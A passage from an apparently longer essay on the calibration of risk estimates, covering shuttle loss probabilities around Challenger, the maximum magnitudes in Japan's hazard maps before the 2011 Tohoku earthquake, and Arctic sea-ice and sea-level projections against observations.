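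NASA had also loosened its standards for cracks in the engines' turbine blades. Under the original rule, a part could fly for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked blade as a failure. NASA instead set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the earliest time at which inspectors had found cracks. It then counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman saw no such decline in the testing of the shuttle's flight software, where the staff treated every late error as serious.

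### Assessments after Challenger

After the accident NASA began to commission probabilistic risk assessments of the shuttle, using the fault-tree methods developed for reactors. One, for the 1989 launch of the plutonium-powered Galileo probe, gave a median probability of losing the shuttle of one in 78. A broader study in 1995 put the probability between one in 230 and one in 76, and a 1998 assessment gave one in 234.

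The estimates rose again after Columbia. A spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that this was "because we have a better understanding" of the craft. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) reports that the 2006 version had a mean of one in 67, with a 90% range from one in 100 to one in 45. That version left out the safety improvements made after Columbia, and its mean was above the top of the 1995 range. The 1995 range is a more direct example of overconfidence than anything management said before Challenger, although the judgement that it was too narrow depends on a later model.

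Part of the gap comes from a change to the shuttle. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, which raised the total risk by about 80%, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). The 1995 analysts could hardly have foreseen this, but they also assumed that a number of components added negligible risk, and they left out micrometeoroid damage to anything except the heat-shield tiles. By 2009, strikes by micrometeoroids and orbital debris were the largest item in NASA's assessment, at 31% of the total risk.

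Foam from the external tank had probably damaged a shuttle's tiles years before the loss of Columbia. In the early 1990s, analysts estimated that the tiles on the orbiter's underside accounted for about 10% of the risk of losing a shuttle. Two tiles had failed in flight by then, one of them after being hit by the debris that was probably foam. Neither failure had damaged the orbiter's skin. The foam that destroyed Columbia hit the leading edge of the wing, which has panels of a different material.

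The 2009 assessment gave a mean risk of one in 85, with a 90% range from one in 123 to one in 59. Hamlin and colleagues considered this highly consistent with the flight record, which was then two losses in 129 flights, or one in 65. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the analysts knew the causes of both accidents when they built the model. The flight record also averages over nearly three decades, whereas the assessment described the shuttle as it was in 2009. The final record of two losses in 135 flights is compatible, at the 90% level, with any constant risk between about one in 380 and one in 22. The top of that range is about 17 times the bottom, whereas the top of NASA's range is about twice the bottom. The shuttle flew only six more times after the 129th flight, too few to test the narrower range.

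### The risk of the early flights in hindsight

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the model to calculate the risk at earlier points in the programme. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, dropped in steps after the accidents, and ended almost ten times lower than it began. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes the newspaper Florida Today's summary of NASA's figures: one in nine for each of the first nine flights, one in ten for each of the next 16, and one in 90 by the end. At those rates, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights and had only a 7% chance of completing 24 without one. Either the agency was lucky before Challenger or the hindsight figures are somewhat too high.

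Benjamin and colleagues then asked how much of this risk a detailed assessment could have found before Challenger. They removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents from the model, and concluded that the true risk on the 25th flight was about five times what analysts would have calculated. A careful assessment would have given roughly one in 50. John Shannon, the shuttle programme manager in 2011, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That may be true of the foam, but engineers had written urgent warnings about the seals. An analyst who had read them would have come closer to the true figure, so the factor of five is partly due to NASA's poor use of what its people knew.

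Benjamin and colleagues used this and other programmes to derive a margin for risks that analysts miss or underrate. For a new system built under time pressure with unfamiliar technology, they suggest adding about four times the calculated risk, and up to nine times in extreme cases. This margin corrects bias by raising the best guess, but it does not widen the range. Its size depends heavily on the programme. Early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets failed about ten times as often as their known risks implied, while the American Delta, developed from an existing rocket, failed almost no more often than expected.

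### Were the engineers well calibrated?

The engineers gave single figures rather than ranges, so coverage can't be measured. Their estimates can still be compared with others by calculating how probable the actual flight record would be under each one. The table treats the risk as constant. It includes two early analyses listed by Benjamin and colleagues, one by Wiggins, with results from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and one by Weatherwax.

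| Probability of loss per flight | Exactly one loss in 25 flights | Exactly two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (NASA management) | 0.00025 | 0.0000009 |
| 1 in 1,000 (Wiggins, highest figure) | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 100 (working engineers) | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 35 (Weatherwax) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 10 (NASA in 2011, for early flights) | 0.20 | 0.00007 |

One loss in 25 flights is about equally probable whether the risk per flight is one in 100 or one in ten, so the record up to Challenger cannot show which figure was closer. The engineers' estimate of one in 100 is close to the final rate of one in 68 over all 135 flights, but they were estimating the risk of the shuttle as it was in 1986. If NASA's hindsight figures are right, they understated that risk about tenfold. They were fortunate that NASA made the shuttle safer after each accident, which lowered the final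 rate.

The estimates on the slips of paper are even harder to score because no shuttle was lost to a main engine failure. The chance of 135 flights without such a loss would be 51% if the engineers' estimate of one in 200 were right, and 99.9% if the manager's estimate of one in 100,000 were right, so the flight record slightly favours the manager's estimate. The 2009 assessment put the risk of catastrophic engine failure at about one in 650. By that standard, the engineers' estimate was about three times too high and the manager's about 150 times too low, although NASA had improved the engines by then.

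The main argument for the engineers' judgement is therefore that they and Ullian based their figures on past failures in the engines and in earlier rockets. Estimates from the record of solid rockets ranged from one in 25 to one in 1,000, a 40-fold spread that includes the rate at which NASA eventually lost shuttles. Management's design objective was 100 times lower than the lowest of these estimates.

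## Maximum earthquake sizes assumed in hazard maps and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake

The scientists who made Japan's national earthquake hazard maps gave no probability for a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, the north-eastern part of the main island. For the stretch of coast where the 2011 rupture began, the official forecast was a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 within 30 years. The magnitude 9 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. Its tsunami went over sea walls ten metres high, left more than 19,000 people dead or missing and flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

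### How mapmakers calculate the hazard

A probabilistic seismic hazard map shows how likely the ground at each place is to shake harder than a chosen level within a given period. Fujiwara, Morikawa and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment for Japan after the 2011 Tohoku-oki*, describe how they made the Japanese maps. They first listed the earthquakes that could affect a site, then estimated how often each occurs, how large it is and how far away. From records of past shaking they worked out the chance that such an earthquake would exceed the chosen level at the site. Finally they combined the results for all the earthquakes on the list. In symbols, the yearly rate of shaking above level *x* is

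λ(*x*) = Σ*ᵢ* ν*ᵢ* Σ*ₘ* *pᵢ*(*m*) × P(shaking above *x*, given *m* and *rᵢ*)

where ν*ᵢ* is the yearly number of earthquakes from source *i*, *rᵢ* is its distance, and *pᵢ*(*m*) is the share of its earthquakes that have magnitude *m*. The chance of at least one such shaking in *t* years is 1 − exp(−λ*t*).

Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, a pattern seismologists call the Gutenberg–Richter relation. This pattern would imply infinitely large earthquakes if it continued indefinitely, so mapmakers usually cut it off at a maximum magnitude. The seismologist Max Wyss (2012) explains that in these calculations each source can produce an earthquake of its estimated maximum magnitude, "but not larger".

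Above the assumed maximum magnitude, *pᵢ*(*m*) is zero, so larger earthquakes add nothing to the map however the analysts vary their other inputs. Evidence cannot correct this within the model, because updating a probability of zero always gives zero. By contrast, someone who gave the shuttle engineers' estimate a 1% chance of being right could have raised that probability after Challenger. A fixed maximum is also unusually easy to refute, because a single larger earthquake proves it wrong.

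### Eight regions and one rupture

At the subduction zone off Tohoku, the Pacific plate slides under Japan at about eight centimetres a year. The last full official assessment before the 2011 earthquake, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価の一部改訂について* (2009), divided this coast into regions and gave each its own expected earthquake. The table shows the largest type of earthquake expected in each region, as Fujiwara and colleagues list them. The last column follows the Headquarters' revised assessment, *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価（第二版）について* (2011).

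| Region | Expected magnitude | Chance within 30 years | Broke in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sanriku | about 8.0 | 0.2–10% | no |
| Central Sanriku | unknown | unknown | yes |
| Miyagi | about 7.5 | 99% | yes |
| Southern Sanriku, near the trench | about 7.7 (8.0 if joined with Miyagi) | 80–90% | yes |
| Fukushima | about 7.4 | 7% or less | yes |
| Ibaraki | 6.7–7.2 | 90% or more | yes |
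| Boso | unknown | unknown | no |
| Strip along the whole trench | about 8.2 | about 20% | in part |

The mapmakers added "background" earthquakes to cover anything the assessment had left out, with upper limits between 7.0 and 7.5 depending on the region.

Each additional unit of magnitude means about 32 times (10^1.5) as much energy. The 2011 earthquake released about 16 times the energy of the largest earthquake in the table and nearly 180 times that of the magnitude 7.5 earthquake expected off Miyagi. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012, *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*) give a rounder figure of 150 for the second ratio.

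The forecast was wrong about how far the fault would slip as well as how long a stretch would break. If every region that broke in 2011 had released its expected earthquake at once, the combined energy would have equalled that of an earthquake of about magnitude 8.3, less than a tenth of what the real earthquake released. When a longer stretch of fault breaks, the two sides also slip further past each other, and in the shallow part of the 2011 rupture they slipped several tens of metres.

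The maps did better on shaking than on magnitude. Fujiwara and colleagues compared the recorded shaking with the level that had a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. In Miyagi the map's level was "6-lower" or "6-upper" on the Japanese intensity scale, which covered nearly all the recorded shaking. In Fukushima and northern Ibaraki the map showed only 5-lower or 5-upper, and some places reached 6-upper. Stein and colleagues say the map gave shaking of 6-lower less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years, or once in 30,000 years. That figure may be right for the southern part of the area, but it cannot be right for Miyagi, where the map gave shaking of 6-lower or stronger at least a 2% chance in 50 years.

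### Why the ceiling was so low

The assessment relied mainly on about 400 years of records. Researchers had traced large earthquakes on this coast back to 869, but the assessors acknowledged that the list before the 16th century was probably incomplete. They knew of no large earthquake off central Sanriku and concluded that a future one was fairly unlikely, although they had too little data to calculate a probability. For background earthquakes, the mapmakers used the largest past event in each region as the upper limit. Fujiwara and colleagues report that people had warned this could produce an underestimate, but that there were "many opposing views" to setting the limit higher.

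The assessors also assumed that each stretch of fault breaks repeatedly in earthquakes of about the same size, called characteristic earthquakes. This assumption fitted Ibaraki well, and also northern Sanriku, which had four large earthquakes since 1677 at intervals of 86 to 112 years. Elsewhere the assessors knew of hardly any repeats, and they drew the regions around the past earthquakes they knew about. They allowed for one joint rupture, of Miyagi and its neighbour, because the two had apparently broken together in 1793.

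A theory from 1980 seemed to explain why the record for Tohoku contained no giant earthquakes. Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori had compared the largest known earthquake in each subduction zone with the age and speed of the sinking plate. Magnitude 9 earthquakes appeared only where the plate was less than 80 million years old and moving faster than five centimetres a year. This was plausible because young plates are more buoyant and fast ones should produce more friction, and both effects would press the plates together more tightly. For Tohoku, where the plate is old, the theory gave a maximum magnitude of 8.2 to 8.35. If no larger earthquakes occurred there, much of the plate's movement had to be silent creep. Stein and colleagues stress that these mistakes supported one another, because the short record seemed to confirm the theory, which in turn made the record look complete.

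### Evidence against the ceiling before 2011

The theory failed in December 2004, when an earthquake of about magnitude 9.3 struck off Sumatra, where the theory's predicted maximum was about 8. The 1980 pattern then disappeared when researchers rechecked it with more accurate plate speeds and more earthquakes. A magnitude 9 earthquake had occurred in 1952 off Kamchatka, further north on the same plate boundary as Japan.

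Geologists had found sand that the Jogan tsunami of 869 carried far inland, and signs of three such tsunamis in about 3,000 years. *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* (2011) notes that neither these deposits nor the Sumatra earthquake had influenced the maps. Even if the mapmakers had used the deposits, they might still have underestimated the hazard. *The Crisis of a Paradigm* (Lacassin and Lavelle, 2015) reports that modellers who worked backwards from the sand estimated a magnitude of about 8.3, from a fault only slightly larger than one official region. The 2011 tsunami reached roughly as far inland as the one in 869, so the 869 earthquake was probably much larger than 8.3. Lacassin and Lavelle suspect that the modellers kept their fault small to agree with the consensus. Even so, their estimate was well above the 7.5 expected off Miyagi, and the mapmakers did not use it.

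*Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) lists the maximum magnitudes that researchers had published for the area. Estimates based mainly on the area's earthquake history ranged from 7.1 to about 8.5, while analyses of plate motion and of earthquakes worldwide gave 8.5 to 9.6. Experts disagreed far more widely than the official figure showed, as they had at NASA before Challenger.

### A limit calculated from plate motion

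Kagan and Jackson's preferred method starts from the movement of the plates. Seismologists measure the size of an earthquake by its moment, which is the stiffness of the rock times the area that slips times the distance it slips. Plate motion builds up moment at the rate

*Ṁ* = χμ*WLu̇*

where *u̇* is the speed of the plate, *L* and *W* are the length and width of the fault, μ is the stiffness of the rock, and χ is the share of the motion that earthquakes release, the rest being silent creep. Over a long enough time, earthquakes must release moment as fast as it builds up. Small ones cannot do this. With each unit of magnitude earthquakes become about nine times rarer in subduction zones, but each releases 32 times as much moment, so the largest account for most of the total. An analyst who knows the number of moderate earthquakes can therefore ask how far up the scale the pattern must continue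 for the total to match the plate motion. With a sharp maximum, the equation to solve is

*Ṁ* = *N* *M*₀ × β/(1 − β) × (*M*max/*M*₀)^(1−β)

where *N* is the yearly number of earthquakes with a moment of at least *M*₀, and β describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as their moment increases.

Kagan and Jackson (2012), in *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts During the Tohoku Sequence*, count 109 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in the Tohoku area from 1977 to 2010, or 3.2 a year. Moment builds up there at about 1.6 × 10²⁰ newton-metres a year. The equation gives a maximum magnitude of about 9.0 when β is 0.64, the worldwide value for subduction zones. If nothing larger than magnitude 7.7 ever occurred, earthquakes would release less than a fifth of the moment, and creep would have to account for the rest. Satellite positioning data published before 2011 suggested instead that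 much of the fault was locked and storing strain.

The estimated maximum is sensitive to the inputs and falls to about 8.5 if only half as much moment builds up. Kagan and Jackson call their own estimates, which range from 8.5 to 9.7, "annoyingly imprecise", though even the bottom of that range is above every value in the official table. They use a "corner magnitude" rather than a hard maximum. Above it, earthquakes quickly become rarer than the usual pattern predicts but remain possible. They put the corner magnitude between 9.0 and 9.7 for all major subduction zones.

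They published this after the earthquake, when a high figure was easy to defend. But the method predated the earthquake, and a 2004 analysis by Peter Bird and Kagan had already given a corner magnitude of 9.6. That analysis implied about five magnitude 9 earthquakes a century worldwide, and five have occurred in roughly the past hundred years. Three of those came before the analysis, so the agreement is only a partial test of it.

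The corner magnitude estimated from the local earthquake catalogue was 7.8 with Tohoku data up to 2010 and rose to almost 11 after the earthquake, while the estimate from plate motion stayed at 9.3. Zöller, Holschneider and colleagues (2014), in *The Largest Expected Earthquake Magnitudes in Japan*, explain that a catalogue alone usually sets no upper limit on the largest possible earthquake. For the whole zone from Japan to Kamchatka, Kagan and Jackson's 95% range from the pre-2011 catalogue began at 8.2 and had no upper limit. The mapmakers had nonetheless set their maximum at the size of the largest earthquake they knew about.

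### How long a record has to be

If a region has a giant earthquake every 1,000 years on average, at random times, the chance that a record of *t* years contains at least one is 1 − exp(−*t*/1,000). Estimating how often they happen requires a record that contains at least two.

| Length of record | At least one giant earthquake | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 110 years | 10% | 0.6% |
| 400 years | 33% | 6% |
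| 1,000 years | 63% | 26% |
| 3,000 years | 95% | 80% |
| 4,750 years | 99% | 95% |

The first row roughly corresponds to the length of the instrumental record, and the second to the written records that the Japanese assessors trusted. For a 95% chance of including even one giant earthquake, a record must be three times as long as the average time between such earthquakes. Surgeons use the same arithmetic to put an upper limit on the rate of complications they have never had. If ten such regions each had a 400-year record, about seven of the records would contain no giant earthquake, and a mapmaker who used the largest recorded earthquake as the maximum would set it too low in all seven regions.

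Short records can also make large earthquakes look more frequent than they are. Stein and colleagues describe 10,000 simulated earthquake histories, each half as long as the average interval between large earthquakes. In 46% of them, no large earthquake occurred, so an analyst would underestimate the maximum size. Nearly all the rest contained exactly one, which made large earthquakes look twice as frequent as they were.

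Pooling records from similar regions can compensate for short local records. Ten similar regions with 400 years of records each provide 4,000 years of evidence, which is why the worldwide analyses gave higher limits than the local ones. Pooling only works if the regions are alike, and many seismologists had concluded from the theory of plate age and speed that they were not. But Kagan and Jackson found no statistically significant difference in corner magnitude between subduction zones.

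### The tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant also relied on a short record. According to Lacassin and Lavelle, the designers based its tsunami protection on the height measured locally in 1960, after a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile sent a tsunami across the Pacific. They did not consider the larger, historically documented tsunamis that nearer earthquakes had caused. The plant's protection was never adequate for waves above 5.7 metres, and the 2011 tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres there.

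This design was older than the official regions, so the regions cannot have caused the original mistake, but they made it less likely that anyone would correct it. A tsunami's greatest height on land is typically about twice the slip on the fault, so limiting the assumed magnitude also limits the assumed tsunami height. Researchers used the same regions in their tsunami calculations. According to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a 1998 government guide had asked planners to consider the largest earthquake they thought possible as well as the largest tsunami on record. That advice was of limited use because most seismologists did not think earthquakes much above magnitude 8 were possible.

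The official assessment did contain one useful warning, a 20% chance within 30 years of an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 near the trench that would shake the ground weakly but raise a large tsunami. It could happen anywhere along some 800 kilometres, so the average for any one stretch was about once in 530 years. That is far more often than the core-melt frequency that WASH-1400 had calculated for all causes together. Fujiwara and colleagues think that preparing for such an earthquake might have saved some lives, especially from Fukushima southwards.

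People on the coast also trusted the limits. The city of Kamaishi's $1.6 billion breakwater collapsed. Stein and colleagues report that 935 people died there, many of whom had time to leave after the warnings but believed they were safe.

### The method, its inputs or bad luck

Stein and colleagues sort the causes of failed maps into bad physics, bad assumptions, bad data and bad luck, and they find that the first three contributed to the failure at Tohoku. They also cite the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China and the 2010 Haiti earthquake, both on faults that maps had marked as low hazard. A list of disasters leaves out places where maps predicted too much shaking, so it cannot show how often maps fail. Their stronger complaint is that mapmakers adopted the method without checking whether it does better than a simple alternative, such as spreading the hazard evenly over a region. Mulargia,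 Stark and Geller (2016) likewise object that nobody has validated the method with objective tests. Geller had already called in 2011 for Japan to discard both the map and the methods behind it.

In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) were "not persuaded" by critics of the hazard maps. They accuse the critics of confusing where earthquakes occur with how hard the ground shakes, which is what the maps forecast. The Miyagi results support them to some extent, since the shaking there was about as strong as the map allowed even though the earthquake was not in the model. This defence does not cover the tsunami, which caused far more of the damage.

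Kawase, a Kyoto University researcher, blames the inputs in *After the unexpected extreme event, the Off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku*. He argues that 110 years of history could not have revealed so rare an event, and that any assumption analysts make without noticing can ruin a forecast. Stein and colleagues partly agree, accepting that any kind of map built on the same assumptions would have failed. The method did let analysts account for uncertainty about the maximum magnitude by weighting several values, and even a 10% weight on magnitude 9 would have included the earthquake in the map. The national model used a single maximum magnitude for background earthquakes in each region, and Fujiwara and colleagues admit that they lacked a working framework for uncertainty.

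Bad luck can explain, at most, the timing of the 2011 earthquake. Kagan and Jackson estimate that a magnitude 9 earthquake occurs off Tohoku every 300 to 400 years, which makes the chance in any 30-year period about 8%. Their interval may be too short, because it gives less than a 5% chance of the 1,142-year gap between the 869 and 2011 earthquakes, unless the historical record missed an earthquake of that size. With a 1,000-year interval, the 30-year chance is 3%. For Japan as a whole, Zöller and colleagues put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 9 or larger in any 30 years at about 20%, and they get nearly the same answer from data that end in 1981. They assume that the usual pattern continues up to magnitude 9 and beyond, which the official model ruled out.

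### What Japan changed

The revised assessment of November 2011 added a "Tohoku-oki type" earthquake of magnitude 8.4 to 9.0, with an average interval of about 600 years. Fujiwara and colleagues calculate that if the mapmakers had known about this type of earthquake, they would have given it a 15% chance of occurring in the 30 years from January 2011. Fujiwara and colleagues raised the magnitude limit for background earthquakes on the plate boundary to 8.0 in most regions. They also proposed two alternative models, one of which treats the whole coast as a single area with a limit of 9.5, so that users can see how much the map depends on the choice of model.

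PreventionWeb's *High risk of powerful quake in northeastern Japan within 30 years* reports that the official committee later raised the chance of a magnitude 7 to 7.5 earthquake off Fukushima from 10% to 50%, but kept the chance of another magnitude 9 in the same area close to zero. The near-zero figure follows from the idea that a great earthquake relieves the strain on its fault. Kagan and Jackson dispute this idea, at least for earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and above, which they find often recur soon afterwards in nearly the same place.

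The government now publishes two ranges for the chance of a giant earthquake within 30 years in the Nankai Trough, further south. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Researchers from Tohoku University and Hokkaido University announce findings*, one is 60% to more than 90% and the other is 20% to 50%. The ranges do not overlap, so anyone who used only one would understate the uncertainty.

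## Arctic sea ice, ice sheets and the ranges of climate projections

Japan's mapmakers relied on one official model, which hid most of the disagreement among seismologists. Climate scientists usually compare a dozen or more models and publish the spread of the results. Even so, by 2007 Arctic sea ice was shrinking faster than almost any model had projected, and glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica were speeding up in ways that the ice-sheet models of the day could not reproduce. Summer sea-ice loss has slowed since 2007, however, and sea-level rise has almost exactly matched the 1990s projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

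### What the spread of a set of models measures

A climate model calculates how the air, oceans and ice respond to a given path of greenhouse gas emissions. Results differ between models because research centres represent clouds, currents and ice in different ways. They also differ between runs of the same model, because a tiny change in the starting conditions leads to different weather and, over time, to warmer or cooler decades. Averaging many runs of one model cancels most of these chance fluctuations. What remains is the forced response, the change caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. An observed trend combines the two:

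observed trend = forced response + natural variability

The real climate supplies only one run. Even a perfect model would therefore usually give a trend somewhat different from the observed one.

To turn a spread of models into a probability range, researchers have to argue that the real climate behaves like one more draw from the same set. That requires the models' results to centre on the truth, and the models to differ from one another about as much as they differ from reality. Neither condition is guaranteed, because research centres each built the best model they could, often with the same simplifications, and nobody drew the models at random from all those that might be right. If every model omits the same process, their agreement does not show how large the resulting error is. A spread can also be too wide if it includes models that fail to match the present climate.

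### Observed and modelled ice loss up to 2006

*Arctic sea ice decline* (Stroeve, Holland and colleagues, 2007) compared the models in the IPCC's 2007 assessment with the record of September ice extent, the area of ocean with at least 15% ice cover. The ice reaches its yearly minimum in September. The paper kept the 13 of 18 models whose average extent in earlier decades was within 20% of the observed average.

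| Period | Observed loss per decade | Average of the models | Runs with a comparable trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–2006 | 7.8% | 2.5% | none |
| 1979–2006 | 9.1% | 4.3% | 5 of 29 |
| 1995–2006 | 17.9% | 6.6% | 6 |

The fastest loss of Arctic sea ice in any model run for 1953–2006 was 5.4% per decade. By 2006, the observed summer minimum had fallen to a level that the models, on average, didn't reach until about 30 years later.

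How badly the models failed depends on the period. If the 13 models' trends are treated as draws from a normal distribution, their 90% range for 1953–2006 is a loss of 0.2% to 5.1% per decade, and the observed loss was 3.4 standard deviations above their average. For 1979–2006 the range is 0.5% to 8.4%. The observed loss of 9.1% was 0.7 points above that range, which is less than the statistical error of 1.5 points in the observed trend. Satellites cover only the later period, and much of the earlier record comes from ships and aircraft.

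One of the two explanations Stroeve and colleagues considered was a rare natural fluctuation. Between 1989 and 1995, unusual winds had pushed much of the Arctic's thick ice into the Atlantic, and the thinner ice that remained melted more easily in summer. But when they ended the comparison in 2001 to exclude the most extreme years, the observed loss was still 6.9% per decade, against 4.3% in the fastest model run.

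The other explanation was that the models responded too weakly to greenhouse gases. Most of them did not represent the mixture of thick and thin ice within each grid cell, which affects how quickly the ice melts, but the two that best matched the satellite record did.

If the average model's forced response was correct, greenhouse gases and other outside influences accounted for only 33–38% of the loss since 1953 and 47–57% of the loss since 1979. Natural variability would have to explain the rest, but no run contained a natural decline that large over the longer period. Unless the real climate had produced a very rare event, the models' forced response was too weak (a bias), their natural variability was too small (overprecision), or both. The 2007 comparison could not distinguish between these faults, although Stroeve and colleagues thought the models as a group probably underestimated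 the effect of greenhouse gases.

### The record minima and the slowdown

In September 2012, four months after that paper appeared, the ice shrank to 3.41 million square kilometres, a record low that still stands, according to an article by the climate scientist Mark England that CleanTechnica (2025) republished. Nature World News' *Arctic sea ice cover second lowest recorded, data shows* (2016) gives about 4.1 million square kilometres for 2016, tied with 2007 for second lowest. Some researchers predicted an ice-free summer, usually defined as less than one million square kilometres, before 2020.

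The loss then slowed. The September 2026 minimum was 4.60 million square kilometres, the same as the year before and more than in 2007 (US National Snow and Ice Data Center, *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest*, 2026). The ice has not recovered, since the 20 lowest minima on record all occurred in the last 20 years. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, finds no significant trend since 2007, but even the 2026 minimum was nearly 15% lower than in any year before 2007.

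In *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (2025), England, Polvani and colleagues measured the slowdown and looked for similar ones in two later generations of climate models. From 2005 to 2024, September ice extent fell by about 0.3 million square kilometres per decade, which was not statistically different from zero. The loss from 1993 to 2012 had been four to five times as fast. Across the models with at least ten runs, the ice declined more slowly than the observed rate after 2005 in nearly 20% of runs on average. This result hardly changed when they kept only the models that best matched other observations.

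An event with a 20% chance is not very surprising. The pause is also a fairly weak test of the models, because the share of runs that showed one ranged from zero to about 40% between models, and models that disagree this much can accommodate many outcomes. Two models never produced a pause, which is some evidence against them. Both warm unusually strongly in response to greenhouse gases. The result is not only hindsight, since Jennifer Kay and colleagues had found in 2011 that two of six runs of one model showed no significant September decline from 1979 to 2005. They concluded that the ice could even grow for a decade or two in a warming climate.

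In over 85% of the models, greenhouse gases and other outside influences alone would have melted more ice since 2005 than actually melted. England and colleagues infer that natural variability has recently slowed the loss. They also cite several studies, most from 2023 or later, which conclude that natural variability contributed at least as much as human influence to the steep losses of the 2000s. If so, chance sped up the loss before 2012 and slowed it afterwards, and the 2007 models underestimated the forced response by less than it seemed at the time. This explanation is incomplete, because about half the models suggest that the forced loss itself has slowed a little, and the standard simulations leave out the recent increase in northern forest fires, which may have cooled the Arctic.

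After 2007 or 2012, a forecaster might have concluded that the models were biased and shifted their range to match the observed rate of loss. At the 1993–2012 pace of about 1.4 million square kilometres per decade, the minimum would have fallen from its 2007 level to roughly 1.5 million by 2026, a third of the actual figure. A forecaster who kept the models' best guess and widened the range in both directions to allow for more natural variability would have been better prepared for the slowdown.

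The pause may not last. In the models that England and colleagues examined, similar pauses had nearly a one in two chance of continuing for five more years and a one in four chance of continuing for ten. Winter ice has already resumed its decline. *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* (Chan, Silvano and Josey, 2026) reports that average extent in February and March fell by 5.8% between 2024 and 2025, the largest yearly drop in the satellite record. The drop was outside the central 95% of changes that current models produce at a similar level of warming, though some runs had larger drops. This is little evidence that the models' range is too narrow, because a calibrated 95% range should miss about two of the 46 or so yearly changes since 1979, and the largest drop is the most likely to be one of them.

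### Rapid ice flow in the 2001 and 2007 ranges

Sea ice floats, so its melting hardly affects sea level. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica rest on land and raise sea level when their surface melts or when their glaciers flow faster into the ocean. The faster flow is harder to model than the melting. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet sits on rock below sea level, behind floating shelves of ice. If the shelves weaken, the ice behind them may flow rapidly into the ocean. The West Antarctic sheet contains enough ice to raise the oceans by six metres.

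In 2001 the IPCC's *Working Group I* report projected that sea level would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres between 1990 and 2100. The range covered 35 emission scenarios and the differences between models, but the IPCC stated that it "makes no allowance for ice-dynamic instability" in West Antarctica, because experts widely agreed that a major loss of ice there was very unlikely before 2100. Leaving out a very unlikely event hardly affects a best guess, but it can greatly affect the top of a range. The models suggested that more snow would fall on Antarctica in a warmer climate, so the IPCC expected warming to change the continent's contribution to sea level by between −17 and +2 centimetres.

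The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gave a range of sea-level rise for each of six emission scenarios. Together the ranges ran from 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, about half the width of the earlier range, although glaciologists had become less certain about the ice sheets. Glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had begun to speed up, and the IPCC acknowledged that this reopened a possibility the 2001 report had judged very unlikely. It attributed the narrower ranges mainly to better information about other contributions to the rise and to a different statistical treatment.

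Part of that treatment was to assume that errors in the contributions were largely independent. In the highest-emission scenario, the expansion of warming seawater added 0.17 to 0.41 metres and land ice added 0.04 to 0.23. If the two errors always went together, the total would be 0.21 to 0.64 metres, which is wider than the published range of 0.26 to 0.59. The assumption is reasonable for many of the errors, but both contributions increase if the planet warms more than expected.

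The IPCC assumed that the recent speed-up of the glaciers would continue at a constant rate, adding about 3.5 centimetres over 110 years. As an illustration, it also calculated what would happen if ice discharge grew in proportion to global warming. This raised the upper limits by 0.1 to 0.2 metres, but the IPCC left the addition out of the main ranges because its scientists thought they understood the process too poorly to say how likely it was or to give a best estimate. The summary for policymakers, as quoted in GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, stated that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that understanding was too limited to provide an upper bound.

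The 2007 figures were therefore the central 90% of model results, and the IPCC did not present them as 90% probability ranges. It stated that it could not assess their likelihood. It also pointed out that the known contributions to sea-level rise from 1961 to 2003 added up to 0.7 millimetres a year less than the observed rise, which might mean that the projections were too low. A reader who treated 0.59 metres as a limit was ignoring several warnings. Scienceline (2007) reported the projection as seven inches to two feet, and explained only afterwards that it omitted ice-sheet flow. Jonathan Gregory, an IPCC contributor, told the magazine that some scientists suspected the recent changes were "transient effects".

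Dutch planners have more to lose than most from a low estimate, and *A history of futures* reports that the Dutch meteorological institute, unlike the IPCC, included the uncertainty about ice sheets in its scenarios. Its range stayed as wide as before, and its values were higher than the IPCC's. An assessor can therefore include a process in the range without giving it a probability, but the ends of the range then depend more on judgement.

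### Measured ice loss and later ranges

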